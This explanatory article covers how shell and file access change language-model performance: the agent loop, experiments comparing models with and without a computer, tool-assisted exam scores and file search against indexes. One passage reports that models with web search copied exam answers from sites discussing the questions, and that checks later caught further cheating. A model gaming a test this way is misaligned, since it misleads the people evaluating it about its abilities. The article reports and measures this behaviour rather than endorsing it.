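# Capability gains from giving language models shell and file access

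## What a shell and file access let a language model do

A language model takes in text and produces text. A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer; the most common one is bash. In the last few years, researchers and companies have connected the two so that the model writes a command, the shell runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. A language model used this way is a shell agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are shell agents best known as programmers' tools, but shell agents are also useful for work that has little to do with programming, such as finding a figure in a folder of reports. How much the shell adds depends on what the model could have done without it.

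Without tools, a language model can draw only on its training and its prompt, the text it receives. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Many models write out long reasoning before the answer. If that reasoning includes a multiplication, the model produces the digits the same way it produces any other text, and nothing outside the model checks them. The prompt and everything the model writes in reply must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

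In this context, a "base model" is a model that has had all its usual training but has no tools. The phrase more often means a model that has had only pretraining, the early stage in which it learns to predict text.

### The agent loop

The software around the model is the harness. Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a programming tutorial, write a complete one in about 60 lines of Python. It works like this:

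1. The harness starts a list of messages. One message explains how to mark a command and that the command `exit` ends the run; the next contains the task.
2. The harness sends the whole list to the model, which returns some text, usually a little reasoning and one marked command.
3. The harness picks the command out of the text by pattern matching. If the command is `exit`, the run is over.
4. Otherwise the harness runs the command in bash, waits up to 30 seconds, and collects whatever the command prints, error messages included.
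5. The harness adds that output to the list as a new message and goes back to step 2.

The model can affect the computer only through step 4. It keeps no memory between calls, so it rereads the whole list at every turn. Each output makes the list longer, and the list has to fit in the context window, so a run needs limits. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed 100 turns and, for most tasks, 65,536 tokens of history. Their harness also truncated very long outputs before the model read them.

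The harness also reports errors to the model as text. In the tutorial's example, a model opens vim, an interactive text editor, which waits for keystrokes that never come. After the timeout, the harness adds an error message to the list, and the model can try something else. If the model doesn't mark its command properly, it gets a reminder of the format. A bad command therefore usually wastes a turn, whereas a model alone would have no sign that anything was wrong.

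### How little software it takes

mini-SWE-agent is a research tool built on exactly this plan, by the Princeton and Stanford group that also made the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The class that contains the loop takes about 100 lines of Python, with somewhat more code for the connection to the model, the place where commands run, and the script that starts it all. Bash is its only tool. Its history is strictly linear: each step adds to the list and nothing rewrites it, so the run log, the full record of a run, is identical to what the model read.

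Each command runs as a separate process, whereas most earlier agents typed their commands into one shell session that stayed open. According to mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ*, the harness could not reliably tell when a command in such a session had finished, a sufficiently bad command could kill the session, and interrupting a command could garble all later output. Separate processes avoid these problems, but a change of directory or a newly set variable lasts for only one command, so the model has to put something like `cd /path/to/project &&` in front of each one. (Some models do so without instruction.) Files persist between commands. The design also makes it easy to move the agent into a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions away from other systems, because the only change needed is to replace the call that runs a command with one that runs it inside a container.

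Other setups are possible. Cheng and colleagues kept a session open and gave their models a separate file editor and a "finish" tool. The mini-SWE-agent developers gave their earlier agent, SWE-agent, a purpose-built interface for searching and editing code, but they now consider much of it unnecessary with more capable models.

The loop is older than its use with a shell. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B model to alternate written thoughts with actions and to read the result of each action before continuing. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. This beat reasoning alone at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that combine several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) then made bash commands the actions, inside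 a container. GPT-4 solved 34.0% of its 200 bash tasks in one attempt and 48.5% with up to ten turns. This comparison overstates the loop's benefit, because the harness stopped each run as soon as the grader awarded full marks, so the model never had to judge whether it was done. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to make that judgment, under a ReAct-style prompt, it solved 20.5%, compared with 34.5% in a single attempt.

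### Three things a computer supplies

Cheng and colleagues divide the computer's contributions into code execution, file management and access to external resources. They gave their models a nearly bare Linux system, with Python and a few scientific libraries, and observed how the models used it on non-programming tasks.

Running code lets a model do exact work such as arithmetic, counting, simulation and trying every combination. In one task, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no word in common. It checked its drafts with a script and found that they were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and that two of them contained "the". It then wrote a program that combined sentence templates, and found 363 combinations that met both conditions. Without a way to run code, a model can only write sentences that might happen to match in length.

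Files let the model work with more text than its context window holds. The documents stay on disk, where the model can list and search them and open only the parts it needs. It can also save intermediate results and read them later. The model can produce a file instead of just describing one. The models in the same study made a clickable map of a Tokyo itinerary, a conference poster, an 11-second video and a piano piece. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these were simple and that the music lacked the expressiveness of a human composition.

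The third function is reaching outside resources, which includes downloading data and installing software. In one chemistry task, the model had to give the properties of compounds from their names alone. It installed a chemistry package, but the package failed because of a version conflict. It then installed Java and OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures, and had the structures by the eighteenth turn. Reaching outside resources requires an open network connection, which many deployments do not allow.

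Averaged over the six stronger models, 21.1% of turns involved file operations, 12.5% computation and 6.2% outside resources. These figures are rough because Cheng and colleagues obtained them by matching patterns in the commands. For example, `grep` counts as file work and `pip install` as an outside resource.

### A folder of reports

The run below is fictional, but its method follows a real run that Cheng and colleagues published. A folder contains five annual reports from a water company. The model has to find the year in which the company repaired the most burst mains, and how many more it repaired that year than the year before.

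The model starts with `wc -c reports/*.txt`, which prints the size of each file in bytes:

```
 412806 reports/annual-2021.txt
 398211 reports/annual-2022.txt
 431077 reports/annual-2023.txt
 405540 reports/annual-2024.txt
 420918 reports/annual-2025.txt
2068552 total
```

Two million characters come to roughly half a million tokens, so printing the reports in full would be costly at best. The model searches instead, with `grep -n -i "burst mains" reports/*.txt`. The option `-n` adds line numbers and `-i` ignores capitals:

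```
reports/annual-2021.txt:3107:Burst mains repaired: 1,204
reports/annual-2022.txt:2988:Burst mains repaired: 1,187
reports/annual-2023.txt:3215:Burst mains repaired: 1,460
reports/annual-2025.txt:3122:Burst mains repaired: 1,391
```

There is no line for 2024. Perhaps the company left the figure out that year, or perhaps it used other words. The model tries a looser search in that one file, `grep -n -i "water mains" reports/annual-2024.txt`:

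```
3064:Repaired failures of water mains, by region:
```

It prints that line and the four after it with `sed -n '3064,3068p' reports/annual-2024.txt`:

```
Repaired failures of water mains, by region:
North    512
Central  433
South    391
West     188
```

The last command leaves the addition to Python, `python3 -c "t=512+433+391+188; print(t, t-1460)"`:

```
1524 64
```

The model answers that the year was 2024, with 1,524 repairs, 64 more than in 2023, and ends the run.

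The commands added seventeen lines of output to the history, from reports totalling two million characters. But a model that stopped after the second command would have wrongly answered 2023, with no error message to alert it. A search only matches words, so the model has to judge for itself whether a "failure" in one report is the same thing as a "burst" in another. In the real run, the documents were industry reports of more than 100,000 tokens. The model listed the folder, searched for "infringement", printed lines 240 to 280 of one file around a hit, and then wrote a script to match infringements with industries.

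### Why one shell can stand in for many tools

The usual alternative to a shell is a set of typed tools, which are predefined functions, such as "read file" or "send message", that the model calls with set arguments. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) needed 60 typed tools for a simulated software company with a chat server, a file store, a code-hosting service and a project tracker. Seven of the tools were just for reading different types of file from the file store. Their bash agents had none of these tools and reached the same services with general programs such as `curl`, which sends web requests, then processed the replies with text utilities.

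Part of the explanation is that shell commands can be combined. A pipe passes one program's output to the next, and a loop repeats a command over many files. In the simulated company, the median call to bash contained four commands, and 94% of calls used pipes, loops or another way of combining commands. When a model calls typed tools one at a time, each intermediate result has to pass through its history. Tools can also be combined without a shell. Mak and colleagues also tested an interface in which the model writes programs that can only chain and loop over typed tools.

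That interface limits the agent to a fixed set of actions. *Terminal-World* (2026), a project that generates training tasks for shell agents, favors a bash terminal over a predefined toolset because the agent can run any command the system offers, in any combination. If a tool is missing, the agent can install or write it. When Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to save scripts for later use, the agents produced scripts that included a reader for scanned PDFs, which had no equivalent in the 60-tool catalogue.

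Language models are also more familiar with shells. Their training data is full of shell commands, whereas a typed tool is usually new to the model, which must work out from a description at run time what arguments the tool accepts. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares shells with tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for typed tools. It finds that this familiarity still gives shells a significant advantage in first-try accuracy on shell operations, but that the advantage is shrinking as descriptions of typed tools enter the training data. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add in *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field, that a terminal returns text (outputs, error messages, logs), which language models already work with, while an agent using a graphical interface has to infer much of what is going on from the visual layout.

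Designers often give a model very few tools. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has fifteen tool implementations to suit models from different companies, but a given model typically uses only two, bash and a file editor.

Typed tools are easier to control than a shell. An administrator can permit or forbid each tool for each user and keep a structured record of who did what. Typed tools also return errors with defined codes. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* describes shell access as all-or-nothing by comparison, because an agent that can search a folder can usually also delete it unless the operating system's permissions prevent it.

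### What counts as a gain

The gain from shell access is a model's score with the shell minus the same model's score without it, on the same tasks, in percentage points:

gain = score with shell − score of the model alone

Cheng and colleagues measure the gain as a model's score with a computer minus its score alone. On the thirty problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, GPT-5 averaged 87.8% alone and 97.9% with a computer, a gain of 10.1 points. When the score alone is already high, the gain in points can understate the improvement. Here, the share of wrong answers fell from 12.2% to 2.1%. The gain can also be negative if a model spends its turns on unproductive commands.

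Even this comparison changes more than one thing. Cheng and colleagues instructed the shell agents to derive answers by running programs, and in the long-document tasks they moved the text from the prompt into a folder. They report no score for the model alone on repairing real software, because those tasks require a sandbox, so the gain there can't be calculated however well an agent does.

Comparisons between a shell and other tools are often mistaken for comparisons between a shell and no tools. Mak and colleagues made the first kind, using the same model throughout. Their baseline agents could already send messages, read files and update the project tracker, and they fully solved about a quarter of the tasks in the simulated company. A model without tools could not have sent any messages. The difference between bash and typed tools therefore reflects the choice of interface, and is weak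 evidence of how much either improves on having no tools.

The other comparison is between a newer and an older model in the same shell. SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" leaderboard for this, where every model attempts the same 500 software problems through mini-SWE-agent. Keeping the harness fixed is sensible because Bin and colleagues find that the model, interface, harness and environment jointly shape an agent's results, and comparing two finished products mixes the effects of all four. But a higher score for the newer model shows only that it is better at solving problems with a shell, not how many of them either model could have solved without one.

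## Experiments comparing the same model with and without a computer

Cheng and colleagues measured the gain by giving seven language models the same non-programming questions twice, once with no tools and once with a computer. To isolate the effect of the computer, they gave the models little more than bash and a file editor, without the many extra features of products such as Claude Code.

All seven models date from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are American. The rest are Chinese: DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Qwen3-Coder specialises in programming, and Qwen3-4B is a small general-purpose model. The questions came from six existing tests:

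- **Mathematics:** the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 16 attempts at each.
- **Physics:** 650 undergraduate problems from 13 subjects.
- **Chemistry:** 450 multiple-choice questions.
- **Biomedicine:** 500 multiple-choice questions that call for expert medical knowledge.
- **Long documents:** 100 questions, with four attempts at each, about sets of documents that average roughly 100,000 tokens.
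- **Instruction following:** 300 requests with constraints that a program can check.

### The gains

The table gives each model's gain in percentage points. The averages are simple means of the published figures.

| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 | +4.8 |
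| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 | +6.1 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 | −3.6 |
| Average | +5.1 | +4.7 | +2.6 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +3.9 | +3.0 |

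The computer added about 3 points on average, with about 5 in mathematics and physics and none in biomedicine. Excluding Qwen3-4B, the overall average gain was about 4 points. These gains were small compared with the differences between models. Qwen3-Coder had the largest gain in the table, but its mathematics score with a computer (41.5%) was less than half of GPT-5's score without one (87.8%).

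Cheng and colleagues write that strong models "consistently benefit" from the computer in all six domains. The six stronger models did gain in 32 of 36 cases, but some of the losses were large. GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine (34 fewer correct answers out of 500), and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 points in instruction following (35 fewer out of 300). The claim is also partly circular, because Cheng and colleagues define a strong model as one that does better with the computer than without it.

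Some of these differences could be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error, but the sizes of the tests allow rough estimates. If the two runs count as independent samples, the 95% margin is about 6 points for GPT-5's loss and 7.5 for MiniMax-M2's. Out of 42 comparisons, about two should fall outside their margins by chance alone. GPT-5's loss is barely outside its margin, so it is weak evidence that the computer lowered the model's score. MiniMax-M2's loss is harder to attribute to chance, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain it. Many of the small gains are also weak evidence of a real effect. For example, GPT-5's gain of 0.5 points in chemistry is two questions out of 450.

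Some results also changed between versions of the paper. *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the first version, reported a gain of 24.2 points for Qwen3-Coder in mathematics, which the later version puts at 15.5. Qwen3-4B's result on long documents went from a loss of 25.0 points to a gain of 1.9, mainly because its score without the computer dropped from 30.8% to 8.6%. Every physics score fell by between 10 and 21 points, and two models that had done worse in physics with the computer now did better with it. Outside physics, the scores of the five non-Qwen models stayed the same. The average gain over all 42 comparisons only moved from 2.4 to 3.0 points, so it is more dependable than the extreme values.

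### Where the computer helped

Cheng and colleagues attribute the differences between domains to how the models used the computer. In mathematics, 43.4% of turns involved computation, far more than in any other domain, because models checked their solutions numerically.

For example, suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 3 or by 7, but not by both. A model might add the 333 multiples of 3 to the 142 multiples of 7, subtract the 47 multiples of 21, and answer 428. That is wrong because the sum counts each multiple of 21 twice, so the 47 must be subtracted twice to exclude them. A one-line program that tries all 999 numbers would expose the mistake by returning the correct answer, 381. AIME problems suit this kind of check because their answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999.

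A computer helps with instruction following in a similar way. The grader tests each constraint with a program, and the model can write much the same program to check its draft before it answers. This matters most for constraints such as an exact number of characters, because language models process tokens rather than letters and are bad at counting characters. The model that wrote three sentences of equal length about medieval history used this method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each gained more than 12 points on the instruction-following test.

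Models used outside resources most often in chemistry (18.4% of turns), because they installed specialised packages such as the program that converted compound names into molecular structures. These packages had little effect on most scores. MiniMax-M2 gained 14.4 points in chemistry, while the other six models gained an average of only 0.7.

The usage figures don't fully explain the gains. In physics, all seven models improved even though only 5.4% of turns counted as computation. Cheng and colleagues identified computation by looking for patterns such as numerical solvers and loops of more than 100 steps. A short script that puts numbers into a formula matches none of their patterns, so the count probably missed a lot of useful arithmetic.

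Biomedicine had the shortest runs, at 6.5 turns on average. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models failed to make full use of the computer. The runs may instead be short because these questions offer little to compute. The most likely diagnosis for a patient depends mostly on medical knowledge, which a program can't supply unless it looks it up.

### Why the weakest model did worse

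Qwen3-4B lost points in four of the six domains. It averaged 23.7 turns per task, compared with 12.6 for the other six models. But only 2.9% of its turns involved file operations and 2.9% involved computation, against 21.1% and 12.5% for the others. Cheng and colleagues describe this as wandering. The model issued command after command, all of which took up space in its limited history, but few of them did anything that a computer is useful for.

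Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to use the computer. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior behind successful attempts more likely. Each task came with files containing background documents, such as encyclopedia entries, fiction or news, sometimes mixed with unrelated files. The model had to find the relevant text and write an answer. The reward depended only on that answer, and a run that reached the turn or token limit before answering received no reward. None of the training tasks came from the six tests.

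After 150 training steps, Qwen3-4B's score with the computer had risen from 32.5% to 53.3% in mathematics, from 49.3% to 63.3% in chemistry, and by 4 to 10 points in the other domains. The average run length had fallen from 23.7 turns to 7.0.

The improvement seems to have come from practice with the computer. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks without a computer, its mathematics score with the computer barely changed (33.1%). When they gave it the computer during training but put the documents in the prompt, it reached only 37.7%, presumably because it could solve those tasks without exploring any files. Training on software engineering tasks did no better, at 36.5%, although it takes place entirely inside a sandbox. Training on mathematics problems in the sandbox did almost as well as training on the documents, at 51.0%.

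Cheng and colleagues also report that the trained model made more use of the computer's functions, with file operations in 7.3% of turns and computation in 7.2%. But the trained model took far fewer turns, so these shares come to about 0.5 turns of each kind per task, down from 0.7 before training. The shares rose because the model ran fewer useless commands, and the zero reward for unfinished runs probably contributed to this.

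The trained model also did somewhat better with no tools. Its mathematics score rose from 46.0% to 51.0%, while its scores in the other domains changed by 2 points or less. Cheng and colleagues think the model carried over a habit of checking its work, because phrases such as "let's verify" rose from about 20 to 37 per answer. The evidence is weak, since a model can write "let's verify" without verifying anything, and 5 points is only one and a half problems out of 30.

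The model also improved without tools, so the rise from 32.5% to 53.3% overstates the benefit of the computer. After training, the model scored only 2.3 points higher in mathematics with the computer than without it. Across all six domains, the computer lowered the model's average score by 3.6 points before training and raised it by 4.9 points afterward, slightly more than the stronger models' average gain.

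Qwen3-Coder, which could already use the computer well, gained less from a shorter version of the same training. Its long-document score with the computer rose by 12.2 points, but its mathematics score rose by only 1.2 and its instruction-following score fell by 2.3.

### What else differed besides the computer

The two runs also differed in their prompts, internet access and token limits.

Cheng and colleagues told the shell agents in the prompt that they "MUST write code to a file and execute it" and should not just think about the answer. The prompt also prohibited programs that contain the answer directly, such as `answer = "A"`. In chemistry and biomedicine the answer is a letter, so an agent that already knew it was still supposed to derive it by computation. The prompt varied slightly by domain, but if this rule stayed in the biomedicine version, it could account for some of the losses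 there. The experiment therefore measures the effect of requiring agents to use a computer, which may be worse than the effect of making it optional.

The agents also had internet access, and AIME problems and their solutions are easy to find online. To guard against copying, Cheng and colleagues reworded the questions and read a sample of the run logs. They didn't run the agents with the network switched off, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from running programs and how much from looking things up. In mathematics, 8.1% of turns used outside resources, but this figure includes installing software as well as fetching web pages.

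The token limits, if anything, favored the models without a computer. A model alone could write up to 65,536 tokens, whereas an agent's whole history had to fit within the same number. (Long documents were an exception, with a limit of 131,072.) The agents didn't always use more tokens. Kimi K2 gained 4.2 points in mathematics with the computer while using fewer tokens than it did alone. But in instruction following, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about six times as many tokens with the computer, and some of its 14.4-point gain might have come from the extra tokens. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether a model alone would have improved if told to check its drafts at similar length.

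The mathematics test is also small, with 30 problems. Solving one more problem on every attempt adds 3.3 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 6.6 points is equivalent to solving two more. Trying each problem sixteen times reduces the effect of luck, but the result still depends on which problems were in that year's exam.

### Developers' scores with and without tools

Companies often publish scores with and without tools when they release a model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.0% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 100% with code execution. Cheng and colleagues tested the same model on the same exam and measured 85.6% and 92.2%. The scores without tools nearly agree, but the gain is 13.0 points in Google's comparison and 6.6 in Cheng and colleagues'. Something in the latter setup, perhaps the prompt or the token limit, must have prevented about half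 of the possible gain.

The AIME can no longer show any gain from computer access for the best models. According to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools.

Humanity's Last Exam is much harder. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe it as a benchmark "at the frontier of human knowledge". It has 2,500 questions from many academic subjects, some with images. Its creators wanted answers that are easy to verify but can't be found with a quick internet search (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026). The best model at launch scored 8.3%.

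The scores below come from three sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) compares five models from three companies. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a collection of published scores, includes DeepSeek's figures.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 49.0% | +15.8 | search, code |
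| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | +11.0 | search, code |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | +8.3 | search, code |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | +13.1 | search, code |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | +17.3 | not specified |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | +7.0 | search, code |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 | search, web pages, code, programs that call other tools |

All seven models gained at least 7 points, which is well beyond chance on a test of this size and more than twice the average gain that Cheng and colleagues found. But the tools were different, and every developer that specified its tools included web search, so these figures can't show how much a shell and files would add on their own. The token budgets were different too. Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens on a question, about 46 times the limit that Cheng and colleagues set for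 most tasks, because the harness condensed its history every 50,000 tokens.

Search also lets a model cheat by copying answers from websites that discuss the exam's questions. Anthropic blocks the pages it knows about and has Claude Opus 4.6 read every run log for signs of copying. If copying is confirmed, the answer counts as wrong. These checks can miss cases. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more instances of cheating. The cheating found later therefore explains almost none of the 13-point gain.

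Sometimes the two scores come from different evaluators. Google (2026) took Gemini 3 Pro's score on the exam from Scale AI's leaderboard but ran the tests with search and code itself, according to its notes on testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that published rankings often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. For example, LLM Reference's *HLE No Tools* includes a score that covers only the 2,158 questions without images.

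Among Anthropic's most capable models, the gain has shrunk as the score without tools has risen. It was 13.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.9 for Claude Mythos Preview and 5.5 for the newer Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. Perhaps stronger models already know, or can work out, more of what weaker ones have to look up. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar scores without tools, yet one gained more than twice as much as the other. That difference could come from how well each model uses its tools or from the tools themselves.

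Some developers now report only the score with tools. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, both with tools.

### Tasks that a model alone cannot attempt

All of these tests ask for an answer in text, so a model without a computer can attempt them. Other tasks require a finished file or a change to a computer system. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes AA-Briefcase, in which agents complete 91 assignments by producing files, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which they carry out tasks in a terminal. A model without a computer could write the right commands for a Terminal-Bench task, but nothing would run them. It would score zero, so the gain from adding a computer would equal the agent's entire score.

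This can make the gain look enormous. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the test, Google DeepMind reports a score of 68.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Measured against a score of zero without a terminal, terminal access adds 68.5 points, whereas search and code together add 7.0 points to the same model's score on Humanity's Last Exam. The first figure shows that the model can do most of the tasks once it has a terminal, but not that a terminal makes it better at solving problems. An average of the two gains would depend mainly on how many tasks of each kind it included.

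Some tasks can belong to either group, depending on how a person sets them up. Software repair normally requires a sandbox, but a programmer could paste the relevant code into a prompt and apply the model's corrections by hand. The shell then mainly saves the programmer's time. For questions about documents, the group depends on the documents' length. Cheng and colleagues could test models alone because their document sets, at about 100,000 tokens, fit in the models' context windows, and the average gain from adding a computer was only 2 points. A model alone would have to answer questions about a collection too large for its context window without having read all of it.

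## Experiments on finding information in files

People often want a model to answer questions about text it wasn't trained on, such as a company's accounts or a user's old conversations. They can supply that text in three main ways.

One way to have a language model find information in files is to put all of their text in the prompt. The text then has to fit in the context window, and models tend to use a prompt less effectively as it gets longer.

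Another is to fetch only the relevant passages through an index, which a program builds in advance. The program usually cuts the documents into passages called chunks. A keyword index ranks the chunks by the words they share with the question, with more weight for rare words. The usual formula is BM25. An embedding index relies on a separate model that turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model turns the question into a vector q, which the index compares with each chunk's vector v:

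similarity = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The highest-scoring chunks, often five or ten, go into the prompt.

The remaining option is file search, in which a shell agent looks through a folder of documents using ordinary commands and no index.

### A file search step by step

In a file search, the model usually lists the files, searches them for a word, reads the lines around a match and processes the results with a script, as in the water-company example. Each step can miss something. In the real run behind that example, published by Cheng and colleagues, the final script identified industries only by the word "industry", so it would have missed a sentence about infringements in "the telecoms sector".

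Harder questions need several searches, because each result supplies the words for the next search. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a professional gamer, with clues about the game's developer, one of the developer's founders and the founder's spouse, a parenting expert. The agent searched for Riot Games and found its co-founder Brandon Beck, then searched for Beck's wife and found Natasha Beck. It next searched for players of Riot's game Valorant and opened a file to confirm that one of them, Max Mazanov, was born in 2002. An agent can also follow such a chain by querying an index repeatedly, but not with a single lookup.

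### What each method misses

Grep finds only text that matches the search pattern, so an agent can miss relevant files if it searches for the wrong words. In an experiment by Curation Labs, agents had to find every passage of a Wikipedia article among 5,164 shuffled files. One agent, looking for the biography of the baseball player Bob Feller, searched for "Bob Feller", "Robert Feller" and "Rapid Robert". But 32 of the passages called him only "Feller", and the agent's list included only 32% of the right files. A search for the surname would have found almost all of them. The strongest models rarely made such mistakes. GPT-5.4 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code both found about 95% of the passages at their highest reasoning effort.

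An embedding index can match different words with similar meanings, but it has trouble with exact figures. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, tested this on the accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat, a 780-page document made up mostly of tables. Some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million), and the line stating the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. With 800-character chunks, 67% of the chunks containing figures had no unit. A better program that copied the headings into each chunk almost eliminated the missing units, but more than a quarter of the chunks still lacked the year.

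An agent that could search the document, view its outline and read any range of lines answered 30 of 51 questions correctly. An embedding index got 8 right, or 18 with the best settings. A keyword index using the same chunks did about as well as the agent, so headings missing from the chunks can't explain most of the embedding index's errors. A more likely cause is that the document contains 58,791 numbers in very similar rows, which have very similar vectors.

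The accounts contain 14,269 numbers written with commas, so a grep search for 48964.89 doesn't find 48,964.89. Tamang and colleagues had to write a version of grep that ignores the commas.

A capable model can partly make up for poorly chosen search words by guessing what the documents are likely to say. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by using descriptions of software changes to search for the files that programmers had edited. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how high the right files ranked in its first ten results. On one set of 472 descriptions, an embedding index scored 0.532 and a keyword index scored 0.498. When a language model added function and file names that the code might contain, the keyword index's score rose to 0.613. The keyword index also caught up with the embedding index on changes from 2026, which were newer than the language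 model, although the model may have known earlier versions of the projects.

Xue and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons had disadvantaged keyword search by using short chunks, which suit embeddings. On the same 472 descriptions, the embedding index led by 0.121 when both methods used chunks, but by only 0.034 when the keyword index covered whole files.

### The same documents in the prompt or in files

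Cheng and colleagues compared putting long documents in the prompt with putting them in a folder. They used the seven models and 100 long-document questions from their main experiment, and gave every model a computer in both conditions. The average score was 35.6% with the documents in the prompt and 49.6% with them in the folder.

This looks like a large advantage for files, but the scores of the same models without a computer show otherwise:

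| Model | No computer, documents in prompt | Computer, documents in prompt | Computer, documents in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5% | 11.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 16.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.3% | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 60.3% | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 24.6% | 30.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Average | 47.6% | 35.6% | 49.6% |

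With access to a computer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11.9% when the documents were in its prompt and 61.8% when they were in files. Without a computer, it scored 60.5% with the documents in its prompt. Moving the documents into files therefore mostly reversed the drop in score from combining a computer with a very long prompt, and the improvement over using no computer was 1.3 points.

DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same pattern, and these two models account for nearly all of the average difference. The other five models averaged 44.1% with the documents in the prompt and 44.3% with files, and three of them did better with the documents in the prompt.

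It is unclear why the two models did so badly. The documents took up roughly 100,000 of the 131,072 tokens a run could use, so some runs may have ended before the model wrote its answer to the required file. But GPT-5 had the same limit, and its performance did not drop.

### Token counts and cost

File search saved a lot of tokens on these questions. Qwen3-Coder used about 103,000 tokens per question with the documents in its prompt and no computer, and about 13,000 with a computer and files. The other three models that Cheng and colleagues measured used 28% or less of the tokens they had used with the documents in the prompt.

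On short tasks, the four models used more tokens with a computer than without one in 17 of 20 combinations of model and subject. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3.2 used 22,000 tokens per question instead of 3,600 and scored 1.1 points higher. Cheng and colleagues report that the computer reduced total token use to between 0.5 and 0.8 times the original, but this depends on their mix of tasks. When the long-document tasks are excluded, the four models used 1.2 to 5.9 times as many tokens with the computer as without it.

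These token counts seem to include each token only once, but an agent's model rereads its history at every turn, so prices are a better guide to the saving. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 cost $0.43 per question when it read long documents in full and $0.13 when it searched them as files through Codex. A single lookup in an embedding index cost $0.02 but was less accurate.

### File search against an index

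Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare all three methods on samples of 200 questions from five tests. BrowseComp-Plus has questions with many clues, like the one about the gamer, and a collection of 100,000 web pages. The two Oolong tests mostly require counting or comparing items throughout a long text. LongBench-v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, and Natural Questions has short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer.

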